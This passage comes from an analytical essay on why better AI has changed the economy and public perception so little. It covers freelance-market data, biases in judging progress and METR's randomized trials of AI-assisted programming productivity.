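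A single slow step can also limit the benefit of speeding up the others. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test on patients, it would still take six years even if AI made discovery instantaneous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan use clinical trials as their example of such a bottleneck. The delays in approving diagnostic systems that Bengio and colleagues described have the same effect.

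Companies may also need to reorganize their work before they benefit from a new tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that factories gained little from electricity for decades. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they reorganized factories around production lines.

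Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails invention by decades, and that this caution is often justified. They cite the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did very well in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors who held back from using it were right to doubt its test score. Adoption in medicine can therefore be slow because rules delay a good system or because evidence shows that a system is worse than it looked.

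### What has happened to freelance work

Capable agents should affect freelance marketplaces early, because clients there buy a finished product and can switch suppliers for the next one. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared.

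That is a modest drop for more than three years, but it is larger than agents completing whole projects could easily explain. In March 2026 the best published result on the Remote Labor Index was no higher than 4.2 per cent, though the comparison is loose because the two figures cover different mixtures of work. Clients probably did some jobs themselves with a chatbot's help, which reduces demand for freelancers without any agent completing a project alone.

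Demand fell, and hiring patterns changed too. Education, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting whom a client would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. If a chatbot can bring weaker work up to an acceptable level, clients have less reason to pay for a strong record. An employment total would not show this change, because the client still hires somebody.

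AI has also created work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher, while freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to be paying for bigger jobs rather than scarcer skills. These are associations, however, and clients with ambitious projects may simply be more likely to want AI.

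Gains in AI-related work can offset losses elsewhere, so total freelance employment could stay flat even if AI had changed the market substantially. The data in these studies also end in March and April 2026, before the large rise in the Remote Labor Index, so they cover a period when agents almost never completed a whole project to a professional standard.

### Would agents that do whole projects shorten the delay?

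In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those improvements. They don't treat the obstacles as permanent. In medicine, for instance, they ask whether simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster.

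They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their project CRUX, frontier agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This claim about capability is separate from the argument about organisations. If the gap is wide, AI would have a limited effect on open-ended work even in a perfectly reorganised company.

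The opposing argument is that the delay applies to chatbots but not to agents. Benjamin Todd, writing about METR's chart in 2025, thought a chatbot could make a worker only marginally more effective. An agent that completes projects lasting several weeks would be more like an employee, and a manager could take on hundreds of them at once. Companies already know how to brief contractors and check their work, so they would have less to reorganize than the owners of steam-powered factories did. New companies could also build their work around agents from the start and take customers from slower ones.

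This argument is strongest for work like that in the Remote Labor Index, where a client sends files and receives a product. It is weaker for most salaried jobs, which involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge and responsibility for mistakes. Todd concedes that human leaders would remain a crucial bottleneck if AI still struggled with messy work that needs a lot of context. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the economy consists of projects that someone can hand over whole.

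The timing of future changes could help settle the question. If Todd is right, demand for freelancers in animation or technical drawing should fall within months of the release of a model that does this work well and cheaply, even among clients who have changed nothing else. If the pace depends on organisations instead, the automation rate could climb to 80 per cent while demand and McKinsey's 37 per cent hardly moved for years. Companies with access to the same models would then see very different gains, with the largest at those that had redesigned their work.

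Both results would mean little if the agents failed outside the test. Repeating Hong's trial with each new model would help to rule that out, because the trial shows whether agents can do an organisation's real work once someone has decided to let them try.

### When a small effect is evidence of weak capability

A small economic effect is evidence of weak capability only to the extent that strong capability would have produced a larger one by now. Two invented cases show how much this can vary:

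| | New drugs on sale after one year | Freelance logo design after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visible effect if AI is strong at the work | 1% | 80% |
| Chance of a visible effect if AI is weak at it | 0% | 10% |
| How much likelier "no effect" is if AI is weak | 1.01 times | 4.5 times |

Someone who thought AI was equally likely to have strong or weak capabilities would learn almost nothing from the absence of new drugs. But if logo design had not changed after two years, they should put the chance of weak capabilities at about 82 per cent.

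The logo case is informative because clients can judge a logo at a glance, need nobody's permission to use it, and have had time to try the tool. But some places forbid AI from giving legal advice, and a structural engineer's calculations are hard to check because finding a hidden error may take nearly as long as doing the work.

Reasons for not using AI can be just as ambiguous. Ho cites a 2025 survey in which 27 per cent of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of those, 58 per cent said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs. That answer combines a reason that suggests weak capability ("not helpful") with two that may only describe an employer's habits ("not required" and "not used").

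McKinsey's flat 37 per cent is weak evidence about capability by this standard, because reorganisation takes time, competition can pass the gains to customers, and a yes-or-no question misses growth in companies that already answer yes. The figure does count against the idea that AI is quickly starting to affect profits at companies that previously saw no effect. The 7 per cent fall on Upwork is stronger evidence about capability, but only for the models available up to March 2026.

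The November models offer a better test of whether organisational delay explains the gap. Clients can commission much of the work in the Remote Labor Index without reorganising anything, and the best agent now completes two-fifths of the projects. If clients are still hiring animators and draughtsmen at the old rate in late 2027, when agents have long been cheap and easy to try, organisational delay will be a poor explanation. More likely, the agents' work will have been harder to check, or less useful to real clients, than we would expect from the automation rate.

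## Why can fast progress feel like no progress?

Better AI may have changed the economy so little because organisations move slowly, but that doesn't explain why people who use the models themselves, some of them every day, think the models have stopped improving.

Most of the proposed causes explain more easily why people misjudge how capable AI is than why they misjudge how fast it is improving. Someone who underrates every model by the same amount will still see that the new one is better than the old one. To miss the progress, they would have to underrate the new model by more than the old one, or overrate the old one.

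### Easy questions, old models and answers that are hard to check

Progress may have moved to work that most people never do. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argues this in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of graduate-level science questions. By September 2024 o1 had outscored human experts, and in December o3 improved on o1's score by 10 per cent. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would not have noticed these gains.

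An invented example shows how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose that an old model answers 98 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones correctly, and that its successor manages 99 and 70 per cent:

| Who is asking | Correct answers per 100, old model | Correct answers per 100, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday user with 95 easy and 5 hard questions | 94 | 98 |
| Researcher with 20 easy and 80 hard questions | 36 | 76 |

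The researcher gets twice as many correct answers. The everyday user gets three or four more, mostly to hard questions, and may be unable to check those answers. On easy questions, the new model makes about one fewer mistake per hundred.

People can also miss progress because they can't check a model's answers. A patient who can't tell which of two confident diagnoses is right won't notice when a model's diagnostic accuracy improves from 60 to 80 per cent. A doctor would notice, but could not judge the model's legal advice.

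Some people also form their opinion of AI from a model that is years out of date. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, although people might expect the voice version to be the smartest. The voice model's knowledge cutoff was April 2024. By May 2026, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of that generation, scored about 30 points below the record on Epoch AI's index. A regular user of voice mode could have talked to it for two years and correctly reported that it had hardly improved.

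Willison also quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to run AI at Tesla. Karpathy observed that voice mode would fumble very simple questions while Codex, OpenAI's paid programming agent, worked for an hour and coherently restructured an entire code base. He gave two reasons for the difference: code is easy to check automatically, and businesses pay well for programming.

This evidence is directly about AI. The largest gains have been in technical work, and at least one popular product ran on an old model, but nobody has established how many people base their opinions on such products. If this cause is important, programmers and mathematicians should report faster progress than people who use the same model to write letters. Everyday users should notice a large gain once somebody gives them hard questions from their own occupation to ask the model.

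The response to o3 is consistent with this explanation. Lovely found that many mainstream news sites did not mention the model in the weeks after OpenAI announced it, despite its large gains on difficult tests. Around the same time, headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times suggested that AI was slowing down. OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until April 2025, so for four months most people could only read about its scores.

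### Comparison with last month's model

The best models have recently gained an average of 14 index points a year. Those points could arrive in one release or in seven releases of two points each. Seven releases a year is one about every seven and a half weeks, close to the seven weeks that a record-setting model has typically stayed in first place.

Two relations from earlier measurements turn these points into something a user might notice. When the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5's horizons at 50 and 80 per cent show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a user whose old model completes one-hour tasks half the time, they give these rough figures:

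| | One release of 14 points | One of seven releases of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| New 50% horizon | 7 hours | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| New success rate on one-hour tasks | 83% | 56% |
| Tasks needed with each model to detect the gain | about 30 | about 1,200 |

The last row gives the number of tasks a standard statistical test needs to detect the difference four times out of five. Few users keep records of their tasks, let alone of 1,200. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor could honestly report no clear improvement seven times in a row, even though the horizon grew sevenfold over that period.

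Epoch AI has measured the size and timing of the steps, but the idea that people compare a model mainly with the last one they used is still an assumption. If it is correct, people who skip several releases should be more impressed than those who try every one. GPT-5 would have been a good test, because users who switched to it from GPT-4o gained about 20 index points at once, while those who switched from o3-pro gained 2.5. A survey that recorded each person's previous model could have shown whether the first group was more impressed.

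A small measured improvement can also feel large. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that Karpathy went from calling AI agents useless to relying on them within three months. He said that in December 2025 the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". On Epoch AI's index, models released around then scored at most a few points higher than GPT-5. People may therefore overestimate a sudden improvement in their own work as easily as they overlook a gradual one.

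### Worse than promised

Publicity can replace the old model as the standard of comparison. OpenAI's promises and the name GPT-5 invited people to expect another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which lengthened the time horizon 36-fold. Someone who expected a leap of that size over o3 was hoping for a horizon of about 66 hours:

| Standard of comparison | Its horizon | GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes is |
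|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.5 minutes | 25 times as long |
| o3 | about 110 minutes | a quarter longer |
| A second GPT-4-sized leap, starting from o3 | 66 hours | about a thirtieth as long |

"Worse than promised" fairly describes the last row, but "no better" is false in either of the other two. Newport kept these judgements separate by praising the technology and criticising the promises. Headlines about a wall conflated them by presenting disappointment that was partly about marketing as evidence that the technology was slowing.

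The critics' own words are direct evidence that expectations mattered, but not of how much, because nobody released the same model under a more modest name to compare the reviews. If expectations are a strong influence, models released with little publicity should get better reviews than heavily advertised ones that improved by the same amount. Disappointment should also fade as people forget the promises, even if the model stays the same.

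### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by a constant percentage. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) describes it as intuitively treating exponential functions as if they were linear.

The classic experiments date from 1975. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a growing quantity, either as a series of numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate the results two years later and give this example of a series:

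| 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 55 | 148 | ? |

Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer for 1980 is 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple model described people's answers well. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as though the multiplier were

α × e^(β × b)

An unbiased person would have α and β equal to 1. For most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, while α varied from person to person. If α is 1, someone who sees the numbers above multiplies by only 1.22 each year and predicts about 400 for 1980, while someone who sees a graph predicts about 180. Both predictions are lower than the roughly 610 you would get by adding the last yearly increase five more times.

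More data did not help people extrapolate exponential series, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Timmers and Wagenaar got better answers by inverting the series so that it shrank. An inverted series could represent the land available per person, for example, instead of the population. When they gave 21 such series to 35 students in Utrecht, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers.

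Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman report that American households with more of this bias borrow more and save less. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* used a test with financial incentives on a representative US sample and classed about a third of it as fully biased. The exact coefficients from the 1970s deserve less trust than the general finding. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls a seminal study of the subject "seriously flawed", though researchers still cite it heavily.

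Expertise does not reliably protect people from exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, cites studies that found the bias in people with advanced mathematical education. Knowing about the bias may not help either. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment on epidemics in which between 83 and 91 per cent of the people asked to estimate case numbers believed that others would guess too low, but they still showed the bias themselves.

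All of this evidence comes from other fields. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", but it does not test anyone's judgement of AI. Extending the evidence from epidemics to AI also has a serious problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew 25-fold. A person with a β of 0.20 would have expected it to grow 1.9-fold, from five and a half minutes to about ten. GPT-5's 137 minutes should have astonished that person, yet many people were disappointed. People who underestimate exponential growth in their forecasts should keep being surprised by new models, so exponential growth bias can explain why somebody didn't expect progress but not why they failed to see it.

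One study suggests that the bias may affect memory too. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average answers formed almost a straight line. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. If people remember AI in the same way, they will think old models were better than they were and new ones worse, which would make progress look slower. A simple test would be to ask people to guess how GPT-4 and a current model score on the same tasks.

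The bias also depends on which measure of AI people have in mind. Recent progress on Epoch AI's index has been roughly linear, so extending a straight line is not a mistake there. The exponential growth of the time horizon is also in dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that the steepest part had already passed. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months is evidence against that timing. The paper's broader point, that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, is harder to dismiss, because real growth usually levels off at some point. A person who expects AI progress to level off is being sensible and may only have the timing wrong.

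The size of the bias depends heavily on how growth is presented. In the epidemic experiment, people judged growth better when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates were much more accurate when the graph had a logarithmic scale. People who follow AI through METR's doubling times should therefore be less biased than those who see only a list of horizons in minutes. If both groups forecast equally badly, exponential growth bias is probably a minor cause.

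### What people infer from a simple mistake

A person who can't count the letters in "strawberry" almost certainly can't do graduate-level physics. People tend to reason the same way about AI models, even though a model's failure at the first task is weak evidence about its ability at the second. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence about its overall performance. As a result, they sometimes decline to use a system that would have helped them.

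Judging AI by its simple mistakes can hide progress if those mistakes persist while other abilities improve. Someone who checks whether each new model still fails at a children's riddle may see the same failure three years in a row. Lovely says that sceptics "triumphantly" amplify such errors, so even people who rarely use AI come across them.

The same habit makes other people too optimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to infer just as much from successes on tasks that humans find difficult, so a headline about a model's success at a mathematics olympiad could persuade readers that it can also do their accounts. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Two people with the same habit can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one mostly sees failures and the other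 mostly sees successes.

A better model can even disappoint more often. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 kinds of task. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to give them. Suppose a user trusts an old model with 10 tasks and it completes 9. The new model seems much better, so the user gives it 30, and it completes 24. The user gets far more work done, but failures rise from 1 to 6 and the success rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

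A more recent experiment found a weaker effect for simple mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts went wrong, with the mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who saw mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 among those who saw them on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

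This result makes it doubtful that simple mistakes have a large effect on use, but participants saw a summary that included the tool's error rate before they bid. A person who watches a video of a chatbot's blunder gets no such figure and may assume that blunders are common. Anthis and colleagues also found that easy mistakes did more to lower people's stated expectations of AI. Any effect on bids may be stronger among people who rarely follow AI news, but that finding was exploratory and needs a separate test.

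If vivid errors matter a great deal, fixing one famous blunder should improve a model's reputation more than a large gain on expert work.

### Harder tasks and higher standards

People get used to new abilities and then ask for more. A user who always gives a model tasks at the limit of its ability will see it fail about half the time each year, even if that limit rises from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. Similarly, pupils who are learning quickly can get the same marks every year if their exams keep getting harder.

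There is a little direct evidence that some experienced users give models harder tasks as the models improve. OpenAI's researchers delegated longer and more high-level work to agents during 2026, but it is unknown whether this weakened their sense of progress. Research on hindsight bias offers indirect support. People consider an event more predictable once they know it has happened, so an ability that seemed remote in 2023 may look like an obvious next step by 2026, although these studies were not about AI.

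Changing the standard for machine intelligence can be reasonable. Chess was once a common yardstick, but people learned from chess programs that a computer could play superbly and do nothing else, so they stopped treating chess as proof of general intelligence. The mistake is to judge the old model by the old standard and the new model by the new one, then conclude from two similar verdicts that little has changed.

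Written records would show how often shifting standards hide progress. If this is common, people who write down now what would impress them in a year should later report more progress than people who rely on memory. If both groups report the same amount, shifting standards are not hiding much.

### Interests and the cost of changing one's mind

Commentators who become known for saying that AI has hit a wall, or that it will soon transform everything, may lose readers' trust if they retract the claim, and opponents will quote the retraction. A vague claim with no date, such as Marcus's claim about a wall or an enthusiast's promise of general intelligence "soon", is easier to maintain than a dated one.

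The best evidence comes from science in general. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collected statements from 13 psychology researchers who had lost confidence in one of their published findings. A survey across disciplines suggested that such doubts are surprisingly common but rarely reach the public record. Scientists have strong professional reasons to correct themselves, so pundits may do no better, though this is an inference.

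Some people who write about AI change their minds in public. In June 2024 Lovely predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint and wrote that progress since GPT-4 had been marginal. Seven months later, Lovely's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025) withdrew the claim that progress had been marginal. If anything, the retraction conceded too much, because the record on Epoch AI's index had risen by only about four points between GPT-4's release and June 2024. Karpathy reversed a sceptical view of agents even faster. Neither was best known for the opinion they gave up, so their cases are weak evidence about people whose reputations depend on an opinion.

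Companies have more at stake than commentators, as the dispute over scaling in November 2024 showed. If interests strongly shape public opinions, experts should change their views sooner in anonymous surveys than in signed articles. People should also change their public position more readily after changing employers than after seeing new test results.

### Causes that make AI look better than it is

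Several things lead people to overestimate AI. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and readers often take fluency as a sign of knowledge. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also overestimate how much time AI saves them on simple tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. It also describes the opposite error, in which practitioners underestimate AI because it is new to their field.

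Demonstrations make models look more capable than they are because companies choose which ones to show. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten and the company films 20 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 88 per cent, so the company will probably have an impressive video. If the next model succeeds half the time, the company will almost certainly have one again. The success rate has risen fivefold, but the public sees two equally impressive videos.

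Enthusiasts who overestimate an old model can be disappointed by a new one because they feel that nothing has improved. Someone who believed in 2023 that GPT-4 could already write reliable legal briefs won't notice an improvement when a later model actually can. Fluent prose can also hide progress, because models' writing was polished before its content was dependable.

People who look for hidden progress can also accept weak evidence for it. Lovely's essay originally cited a study in which Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44 per cent more materials. MIT later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse, and TIME removed the reference. The essay's test scores don't depend on that study, but the study had been the most concrete sign that hidden progress was already speeding up science.

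### How strong the evidence is

Ranked by the evidence that each one makes progress hard to see, the causes come out as follows:

| Rank | Cause | Best support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits of experience | Gains are largest in expert work, and a popular product ran on a two-year-old model | How many people judge AI from such use |
| 2 | Inferences from simple mistakes | Experiments with AI systems | Any measure of perceived progress over time, and a clear effect on use |
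| 3 | Small, frequent releases | Measured gains and intervals | Proof that people compare mainly with the previous model |
| 4 | Raised expectations | Critics' own statements about GPT-5 | The same model judged with and without publicity |
| 5 | Exponential growth bias | Many experiments in other fields | Any test on AI, and a reason why people aren't pleasantly surprised |
| 6 | Reputation and interests | A survey of scientists about their own findings | Evidence on people who comment on AI |
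| 7 | Adaptation and moving standards | OpenAI researchers delegating harder work, and studies of hindsight | Evidence that either one hides progress |

The last three explanations of how people see AI are conjecture, although exponential growth bias itself is well established. Misplaced confidence in AI advice, one of the causes of overestimation, has experimental support. The effect of selected demonstrations follows from arithmetic, but nobody has measured how much of the public's impression comes from them.

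The ranking is a poor guide to the size of each effect, because the causes overlap. A voice-mode user who laughs at a blunder is using an old model, asking an easy question and generalising from a vivid mistake, all at the same time. A blind trial could separate some of these effects. Researchers would give people last year's best model and this year's without labels, have them use both on their own work, and ask which is better and by how much. Hiding the labels would remove the influence of publicity and reputation, and comparing models a year apart would avoid the problem that changes between releases can be too small to notice. If most people still saw no difference, the most likely explanations would be that their tasks were too easy to reveal one or that the newer model was no better at their kind of work.

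## How accurate are people's own reports of what AI does for them?

Judging whether AI helps at all, like telling two models apart, requires a comparison. Most people feel able to make that judgement, but they have seen only one side of the comparison. A programmer may know that a job took three hours with AI, but can only guess that it would have taken four without it. To check such guesses, researchers have to randomly assign when people may use AI and then compare the times. METR did this in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

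### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

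A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI on 136 of them but not on the other 110. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy:

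| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers' estimate is still far outside the interval.

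The trial defines the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages give 34 per cent. By chance, though, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

log(time) = constant + effect × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + slope × log(forecast time)

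This amounts to comparing tasks that the developers expected to take the same amount of time. An effect of 0.174 means 19 per cent more time, because exp(0.174) is 1.19.

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. A developer who knows it took 119 minutes and believes AI saved 20 per cent must think it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

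### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and 143 hours of labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
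- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle slightly more often.

The evidence counted against six explanations for the slowdown, including outdated models, cheating and the choice of statistical method. It was unclear or mixed for the other ten, which include lack of practice and a willingness to work more slowly if the work is easier. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, which weakens the first of these. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Work that feels easier may also seem to have gone faster, but the trial can't confirm this. Becker and colleagues call the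 analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test many explanations separately.

In the same study, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take when a task allowed AI. Those tasks also took 19 per cent longer, so developers wrote roughly a quarter more code per hour actually worked. Counting lines of code would therefore have hidden the slowdown and shown a gain close to the one the developers believed in.

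The 19 per cent figure applies to experts using the tools of February to June 2025 on code they knew well. It is not an estimate for the tools of late 2026, because the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 26 points since June 2025. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up, and the developers who stayed away

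METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Effect of AI on time | 19% more | 18% less | 4% less |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% more | 38% less to 9% more | 15% less to 9% more |

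The estimate for the original group changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged". METR writes a speedup as a negative percentage, which makes the two figures easy to confuse. However, both new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI had no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

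Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 1.9 hours each and three take half an hour each. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26 per cent. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5 per cent.

METR therefore believes the true speedup was probably larger than its figures show. That inference depends partly on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt this. Developers are unlikely to mistake twenty hours for two, but they may have withheld other tasks on which AI would have saved little time. The lower pay probably drove some people away too.

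Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers worked on a second task while an agent was busy with the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", while the February post calls them very weak evidence about its size. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and developers are missing. Adjustments that deliberately lean towards high values raise METR's overall estimate from a 6 per cent speedup to 20 per cent.

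### Estimating time saved from transcripts

If people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tested this on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026. A language model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR then divided the estimated time by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Someone who was active in 18 such periods, or three hours, and got nine hours' worth of work done would have a time savings factor of 3.

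The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats each as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the person became, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In one staff member's sample, such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time without AI.
- The seven people were specialists in their tasks and would often have been quicker than the imagined engineer.
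- The transcripts leave out meetings and everything else people did without the agent. Someone with a factor of 4 for half the day and no gain in the other half has an overall factor of 2.5.
- In most of the 34 cases where METR had a human estimate to compare, the model's estimate was longer.

The method also misses time a person spends reading the agent's code without typing. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex, because they would have built less, or built differently, without AI.

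Several staff members also gave their own estimates, all lower than the calculated factors. The calculated factors were probably too high, so the gap doesn't show that the staff underrated AI. But the two methods disagree and there is no trial to check them against, so the true effect could be anywhere in a wide range.

### What people reported in 2026

In *AI in Science*, a survey of more than 600 researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, scientists reported that AI saves them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). In a 40-hour week, that would mean the same work used to take 47 hours, a reduction of 15 per cent. The developers in METR's study believed AI had reduced the time their work took by 20 per cent, when it had increased it. The scientists may still be right, since they had newer tools and did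 different work, but their own estimates can't confirm it. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output, which they would need to subtract to give a true saving.

Participants in a summer pilot run by OpenAI gave a much larger figure. They thought the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). Both claims could be true if scientists use AI for only part of the week, since halving 14 hours of work saves seven. Google and OpenAI both sell AI, so they have an interest in showing large savings.

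Averages like these hide large differences between people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9 per cent who said it saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of the hours saved.

In the spring, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but that speedup may matter little to the project. METR's own staff, who know the trial results best, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect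 public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

OpenAI's researchers use agents more heavily than almost anyone. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 by November. In September OpenAI described a "broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but added that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. For instance, its researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more computing power. The November update, Udinmwen reports, still calls humans "central to AI development".

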